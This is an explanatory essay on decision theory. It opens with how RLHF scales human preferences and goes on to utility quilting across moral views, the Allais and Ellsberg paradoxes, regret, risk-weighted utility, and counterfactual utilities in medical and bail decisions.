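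Computer systems that learn human preferences face the same choice of scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a system learns from people's comparisons between pairs of answers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, notes that such methods assume a reward function can represent people's preferences, and usually assume that people choose by a version of the logit formula, with a parameter for how consistently they pick the better option. Doubling every utility and halving that parameter predicts the same choices, so a system that uses one value of the parameter for everybody sets the scale by consistency. Someone who picks the better answer 88% of the time gets a utility difference of two units, and someone who picks it 73% of the time gets one. If the system then averages their utilities, the more consistent person counts double, although she may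 not care any more than the other. The paper suggests alternatives such as multiple objectives or partial rankings, which can avoid a common scale but leave some choices open.

### Ranking pairs of view and outcome

*Utility Quilting* would have the person compare the views directly. Its utility function covers pairs of a view and an act, such as "eating meat is wrong and I eat the burger". If her preferences over lotteries on these pairs satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, one utility function represents them all and includes the scale for each view. She can find the scale by asking how likely it would have to be that eating meat is wrong before she switched to the salad. If the answer is 10%, the stake is nine times as large if eating meat is wrong as it is if eating meat isn't wrong. She needs one fewer answer of this kind than there are views.

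This is the best of the three proposals for someone who can answer the question. It shows her the assumptions that normalization hides, and it supplies the common scale that expected expected utility needs. But her answer is itself a moral judgement, and she may be as unsure of it as she was about meat. If she can't decide whether she would switch at 10% or at 30%, the stake could be 9 or 2.33, and she has the averaging problem again. *Utility Quilting* proposes adding the scale to the description, so that the utility function covers views, scales and outcomes. She would then have to compare the stakes across scales, and she might be unsure of that comparison too.

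The approach also excludes some moral views. *Utility Quilting* assumes that every moral view satisfies the axioms, but someone might take seriously the view that no odds could justify eating meat. No finite stake can represent that view, and an infinite stake would make it determine what she eats at every meal, however unlikely she thought the view was.

An observer also can't check the scale by watching her order lunch. If she orders the salad, she may think that eating meat is probably harmless but would be terrible if it were wrong, or that it is probably wrong but not very important. As with Mr. Smith's bets, nobody can change the stakes for her without also changing her beliefs.

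Suppose she hears an argument about animals and stops ordering burgers. On this approach, her utility function over pairs hasn't changed, and she has only revised the probability that eating meat is wrong. In the discussion below the post, its anonymous author compared such a person to a father who plays chess to win, learns that his daughter has homework, and starts making bad moves to end the game sooner. His moves look inconsistent only to someone watching just the board. A reader asked how an outsider could tell a person who had revised her moral beliefs from one whose choices were simply inconsistent. The author replied that an outsider probably couldn't.

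## Whether attitudes to risk belong in the outcome or in the preference

An outsider has the same trouble with Allais's lotteries. Many people choose between them in a way that no utility function over money can explain. They may be making a mistake, the outsider's description of the outcomes may omit something they care about, or the outsider may be wrong to assume that they maximize expected utility.

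### Allais's lotteries

Suppose someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. She chooses between L1 and L2 and then, separately, between L3 and L4.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| L2 | £0 | £5m | £1m |
| L3 | £1m | £1m | £0 |
| L4 | £0 | £5m | £0 |

Many people choose L1 over L2 because they would rather not risk a million pounds they could have for certain. They also choose L4 over L3 because a 10% chance feels much like an 11% chance and the prize is five times as large.

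*Chance Neutrality and the Swamping Problem for Reliabilism* (2017) derives a contradiction from these choices. If £0 has a utility of 0, preferring L1 to L2 requires

u(£1m) > 0.89u(£1m) + 0.10u(£5m), or 0.11u(£1m) > 0.10u(£5m).

Preferring L4 to L3 requires the opposite, 0.10u(£5m) > 0.11u(£1m). No utility curve of any shape can satisfy both inequalities, whereas Rabin's theorem was about curves that bend too sharply.

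The table shows where the conflict comes from. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under L1 as under L2, and the same under L3 as under L4. Without that column, L1 is identical to L3, and L2 to L4. Expected utility theory requires people to ignore any column where their options pay the same. This requirement is the independence axiom in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory and the *sure-thing principle* in Savage's. Savage admitted in 1954 that he had at first made the common choices. After arranging the tickets this way, he decided he had made an error and switched to L3, but many other people don't switch after seeing the table.

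### A worse way to win nothing

Ticket 1 pays nothing under both L2 and L4. But someone who chose L2 may bitterly regret giving up a certain £1 million, while someone who chose L4 can tell herself that she would probably have won nothing anyway. The philosopher John Broome argued in 1991 that an analyst can treat winning nothing under L2 and winning nothing under L4 as different outcomes.

Suppose £0, £1 million and £5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5, and winning nothing after giving up a certain million has a utility of −R. Then L2 is worth 0.89 + 0.15 − 0.01R, or 1.04 − 0.01R. L1 is worth 1, so it is better than L2 if R is above 4. L4 is still worth 0.15 and L3 0.11, so the common choices of L1 over L2 and L4 over L3 both maximize expected utility when R is above 4.

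An R above 4 means the regret is more than four times as bad as going from £1 million to nothing, which is a lot. The minimum R depends on how much she wants the larger prize. If £5 million has a utility of 1.2 instead of 1.5, R only has to exceed 1.

### Weighting the probabilities

Lara Buchak, in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, leaves the outcomes alone and changes the rule. A person starts with the utility of a lottery's worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well:

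value = u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …,

where x₁ is the worst outcome, x₂ the next worst and so on, and pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or better. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person gives less weight to improvements she may not get. With the same utilities as before, this produces the common choices.

| Lottery | Calculation with r(p) = p² | Value | Expected utility |
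|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5 | 0.985 | 1.04 |
| L3 | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| L4 | 0.10² × 1.5 | 0.015 | 0.15 |

Cumulative prospect theory weights probabilities in a similar way, but it is meant to predict choices, while Buchak claims that the choices are rational. On her view, utility measures how much someone wants each outcome, and the risk function r measures how she trades off the chance of a good result against the risk of a bad one.

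The squared function doesn't explain every choice of this kind. In an experiment that Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1979, 80% of participants preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. With squared probabilities, the weight on 4,000 is 0.64 times the weight on 3,000 in both pairs, so anyone who used them would choose the 3,000 both times or the 4,000 both times. A milder function, the average of p and p², can explain both majority choices. If 3,000 is worth 0.75 of 4,000, the certain 3,000 comes to 0.75 and the 80% chance of 4,000 to 0.72, while the 20% chance of 4,000 comes to 0.120 and the 25% chance of 3,000 to 0.117.

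### Whether finer outcomes excuse anything

Richard Pettigrew replied to Buchak in 2015 that expected utility theory can accommodate the people she describes if their outcomes include the riskiness of the act that produced them. One way is to subtract the same amount from the utility of every outcome in a lottery. Subtracting 0.055 throughout L2 lowers its expected utility from 1.04 to 0.985, which is Buchak's figure. Deductions of 0.098 for L3 and 0.135 for L4 reproduce the rest of her column.

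But an analyst can do this for any rule that gives each lottery a number. Someone who ranked lotteries by the number of letters in their names would also maximize expected utility if "£1 million from a lottery with a long name" counted as a separate outcome. Circular preferences disappear in the same way, as they did with coffee, tea and cola. In the handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, Johanna Thoma points out that if outcomes are described so finely that none occurs twice, no one's choices can reveal a circle.

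Broome argues that reason requires indifference between some outcomes that an analyst could describe differently. In his example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. An analyst can make these preferences non-circular by treating "home after turning down the mountains" and "home after turning down Rome" as different outcomes. Broome allows this only if it is reasonable to care about the difference. It may be reasonable to care about cowardice, but it is not reasonable to care about the length of a lottery's name.

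By this standard, people who would regret losing a certain million are rational to choose L1 and L4. Someone who thinks winning nothing is equally bad whether or not they gave up a certain million, but still makes both choices, must find another reason or admit a mistake. Broome's answer therefore works, but the axioms alone no longer determine who is consistent, because someone must first judge what it is reasonable to care about. An adviser can discuss that with her client, but a forecaster can observe only choices, so she needs another restriction, such as using the same R for every lottery the person faces.

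### Who would refuse the news

Regret and Buchak's rule lead to the same choices among Allais's four lotteries, but they can lead to different choices when a person learns something before she chooses. Suppose she can find out whether her ticket is one of the first 11.

Someone who follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² prefers L1 to L2, but would end up with L2 if she first learned whether her ticket was one of the first 11. If it isn't, she gets £1 million either way. If it is, she must choose between a certain £1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of £5 million. The gamble is worth (10/11)² × 1.5, or about 1.24, so she takes it. She would therefore pay not to find out about her ticket before choosing. Buchak accepts that rational people sometimes refuse free information, but many of her critics find this hard to believe.

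The news does not harm someone with an R of 5. She values the gamble at (15 − 5)/11, or 0.91, so she keeps the certain £1 million, as she would have without the news.

Her problem is instead with the choice between L3 and L4. Without the news, she picks L4, worth 0.15. If she hears that her ticket is one of the first 11, she can have £1 million for certain, and she takes it because she would regret giving it up. Her expected utility falls to 0.11. She too would pay to stay ignorant, but her reason is easier to understand, since without the news she has no certain million to regret giving up.

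With these numbers, an observer could tell the two people apart by which news each refused. The test is less reliable in general, because some weighting functions other than p² also lead to a refusal in the second choice. If the analyst always sets Pettigrew's deductions to match Buchak's formula, no choice could distinguish her rule from outcomes that carry those deductions.

### Chances as something to want

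Some preferences fit neither expected utility nor Buchak's rule. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal need and equal rights to treatment. Most people think the hospital should toss a coin instead of just giving the kidney to one of them. The economist Peter Diamond raised this kind of case in 1967. If the two outcomes are equally good, a coin toss between them has the same expected utility as giving the kidney to Ann or to Bob outright. Buchak's rule can't rank the toss higher either, because it never values a lottery above its best prize.

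Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, count this against her theory. They extend Jeffrey's theory so that people can assign values to what would have happened as well as to what does happen. Suppose "Ann gets the kidney, and Bob would have got it if the coin had landed the other way" is worth 1, while "Ann gets the kidney, however the coin lands" is worth 0.8. Suppose the same values hold with the names reversed. Tossing the coin is then worth 1, and giving the kidney away without a toss is worth 0.8. They treat Allais's choices the same way, since losing is worse when one would otherwise have had a certain prize.

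The economist Paul Samuelson defended independence in 1952 by arguing that a coin can't land both heads and tails, so what someone would get from tails shouldn't affect how she values what she gets from heads. Bradley and Stefánsson find two separate ideas in this argument. *Ethical actualism* is the view that only what actually happens matters, and *separability* is the view that the value of what would happen under one condition doesn't depend on what would happen under another. They show that neither implies the other and that expected utility needs both. A reader can therefore agree with Samuelson that only what actually happens matters without accepting independence.

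Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How valuable are chances?*, give a different argument against the same target. *Chance Neutrality* is the claim that once a person takes as given whether something is true, she should not care what its chance was. They prove that if Chance Neutrality holds, and people also match their beliefs to the chances they know about (the *Principal Principle*), then the value of a lottery must be the average of the values of its prizes, weighted by their chances. They think Allais's choices are rational and break this rule. Since they also accept the Principal Principle, they reject Chance Neutrality.

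This conflicts with Abbas and Cadenbach's rule that a probability must never be an attribute. But their test for a direct attribute is whether the decision maker would still care about it once all the uncertainty was gone, and the answer varies from case to case. A firm whose machine has run all year without a breakdown has no reason to care how reliable it was. Bob's family, knowing that Ann got the kidney, may still care very much whether he ever had a chance, in which case his chance passes the test. The rule is therefore good advice for firms that want money but too strong to apply to everyone.

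Abbas and Cadenbach could keep the rule by writing "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" as an outcome. That redescribes the chance as part of the outcome. Savage's theory would also then require people to rank more impossible acts, including one that gives Ann the kidney after a fair toss in every state.

### What would have happened otherwise

Statisticians are having a similar argument about medicine. A doctor whose first priority is to do no harm may think it worse to kill a patient with a new drug than to let one die by withholding it. A *counterfactual utility* can represent this view because it depends both on what happens to the patient and on what would have happened under the other treatment.

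Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, show how this can go wrong. A player must use either a gun that kills with probability 1/6 or one that kills with probability 1/7. If the results are independent, the probability that the safer gun spares a player the other would have killed is 1/6 × 6/7, or 6/42. The probability that it kills a player the other would have spared is 5/6 × 1/7, or 5/42. If these deaths count twice as much as the rescues, they outweigh the rescues by 5 to 3, and the player should pick the more dangerous gun.

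Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same numbers can make sense in another setting. Suppose 6/7 of arrested people avoid rearrest if a judge demands cash bail, and 5/6 avoid it if she releases them. She may still prefer release, because she thinks it worse for a court to cause a crime than to fail to prevent one. But she would reach the same decision with an ordinary utility function that counted bail as a harm, as long as the harm was more than 1/42 of the value of avoiding a rearrest. That seems closer to the usual complaint that bail burdens everyone who has to pay it, including people whose later behaviour it doesn't change.

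A second objection concerns circular preferences. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) describe three hypothetical tuberculosis treatments and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Treatment | Worse result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 keep a latent infection (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensive drug resistance (2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
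| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop resistance to weak drugs (3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

If a patient's results under different treatments are independent, strong antibiotics do better than no treatment for 58% of patients, weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for 58%, and no treatment does better than weak antibiotics for 69%. A doctor who always moves to the treatment that is less likely to leave a patient worse off will therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment. All three have an average rank of 3.5, so an ordinary utility function that used the ranks would give them equal expected utility.

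Koch and colleagues prove that counterfactual utilities can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, provided the preferences cover what would have happened as well as what did. "Weak antibiotics instead of strong ones" and "weak antibiotics instead of nothing" are then different options, so the preferences don't form a circle. Broome would allow this distinction only if the difference were worth caring about, which a proof of consistency can't establish.

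The doctor still has to choose. She could compare all three options at once by counting how many of the other two each one beats, on average across patients. Not treating scores 1.11, strong antibiotics 1.00 and weak antibiotics 0.89. This is a proper ranking, but it puts not treating above strong antibiotics, and she would conclude the reverse if weak antibiotics didn't exist.

Each patient gets only one treatment, so a trial can't show how many patients who did badly on a drug would have done well without it. Sawant and Stensrud's figures for strong antibiotics show only that between half and two-thirds of patients would benefit. Koch and colleagues describe a class of counterfactual utilities that trials can estimate, which add up a separate score for the result of each treatment. With only two treatments, these always recommend the same one as some ordinary utility function, so they offer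 something new only when there are three or more.

Koch and colleagues also use regret to explain Kahneman and Tversky's choices between 3,000 and 4,000. Their formula adds 1 − exp(−λd) to a prize, where d is the prize minus what the other lottery would have paid. It gives the common choices when λ is at least 0.003. But at 0.003, winning nothing when the other lottery would have paid $4,000 is as bad as losing about $163,000. So regret can produce the pattern, but people's actual regret must be much smaller than this, which makes the formula weak evidence that regret does produce it.

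In a May 2026 post on his blog about an earlier version of the paper, Andrew Gelman wrote that he didn't see the appeal of such utilities and had never thought that regret made sense as part of decision theory. In another post, he allowed that they may describe people's psychology, but not how an institution should decide. That distinction is sensible for a hospital, which answers for all its patients and can't feel regret. It is less obvious that a patient choosing for herself should ignore how she would feel afterwards.

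### Ellsberg's urn

The probabilities in Allais's lotteries are known, but in 1961 Daniel Ellsberg published an example in which some of the probabilities are unknown. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. A person draws one ball and wins $100 if it has the right colour.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
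| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on black or yellow than on red or yellow. The first choice implies that they think red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse. Changing the shape of the utility function can't reconcile the two choices, because every bet has the same two prizes. As in the Allais paradox, the preference reverses when the payoff changes in a column where both options pay the same, here the yellow one.

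People who choose this way seem to dislike *ambiguity*, or not knowing the probabilities. An analyst can again represent that dislike in several parts of the model. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed that a person has a set of probabilities and values each bet by its lowest expected utility across that set. In 1992, Rakesh Sarin and Robert Winkler proposed keeping one probability for each colour and adjusting the utilities for ambiguity. Bradley (2016), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the value of chances*, suggests that chances may have diminishing value, so that going from no chance to a one-third chance is worth more than going from one-third to two-thirds.

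The table gives a simple version of each. The first column allows any share of black balls from 0 to 2/3. The second gives each colour a probability of 1/3 and makes losing an ambiguous bet 0.1 worse than losing a clear one. In the third, the value of a chance is its square root, and "no black balls" and "no yellow balls" are equally likely.

| Bet | Lowest probability | Adjusted utility | Diminishing value of chances |
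|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.577 |
| Black | 0 | 0.267 | 0.408 |
| Red or yellow | 0.333 | 0.633 | 0.789 |
| Black or yellow | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.816 |

All three columns fit the common choices, so we can't use those choices to pick between them. The square root bends like the engineer's curve for reliability. Her curve was a mistake because her firm cared only about breakdowns, but someone who does value chances in this way isn't making that mistake. To fit the common choices, though, the curve has to flatten as chances rise, whereas the squared function that fits Allais's choices gets steeper. Squaring in the third column would imply a preference for the bet on black.

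Gilboa and Schmeidler's model mixes belief with attitude, although it appears to put ambiguity among the beliefs, where evidence can reduce it. Suppose one person thinks the share of black balls is between 1/4 and 5/12, and values every bet by its lowest probability of winning. Another thinks the share could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and gives a weight of 0.625 to the lowest probability and 0.375 to the highest. Both value the bet on black at 0.25 and the bet on red or yellow at 0.583. From these values, an observer can't tell whether someone knows more or is less pessimistic.

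The lowest-probability rule also has Buchak's difficulty with news. Someone who prefers black or yellow to red or yellow may learn, before she commits, that the ball isn't yellow. She then has to choose between black and red, and she prefers red. If she learns instead that the ball is yellow, both bets win. So whatever she learns, she will be at least as happy with red or yellow, the bet she first rejected.

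Howard Raiffa suggested a way to escape the ambiguity. Someone who must bet on a single colour can toss a coin and bet on black if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. Her chance of winning is then exactly 1/3 whatever the mix, the same as for red. This should satisfy a person who dislikes only unknown probabilities. But someone who expects to feel foolish if she loses on a colour she knew nothing about may still prefer red, and an adjusted utility describes her better.

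The difference matters to a firm that is unsure about demand. Suppose a risk-neutral firm is choosing between machine A, which yields a certain 100, and machine B, which yields 180 if demand is strong and nothing otherwise. The firm knows only that the probability of strong demand is between 0.5 and 0.7. Under the lowest-probability rule, B is worth 90 and the firm buys A. If market research narrows the range to between 0.58 and 0.62, B is worth at least 104.4 and the firm buys it. Suppose instead that the manager accepts 0.6 as his best estimate but fears being blamed if he buys B on a guess and demand is weak. He values B at 108 minus 0.4 times the loss he attaches to being blamed, so he buys A if that loss is above 20. Research might protect him, but the owners could also do so at lower cost by promising not to hold the result against him.
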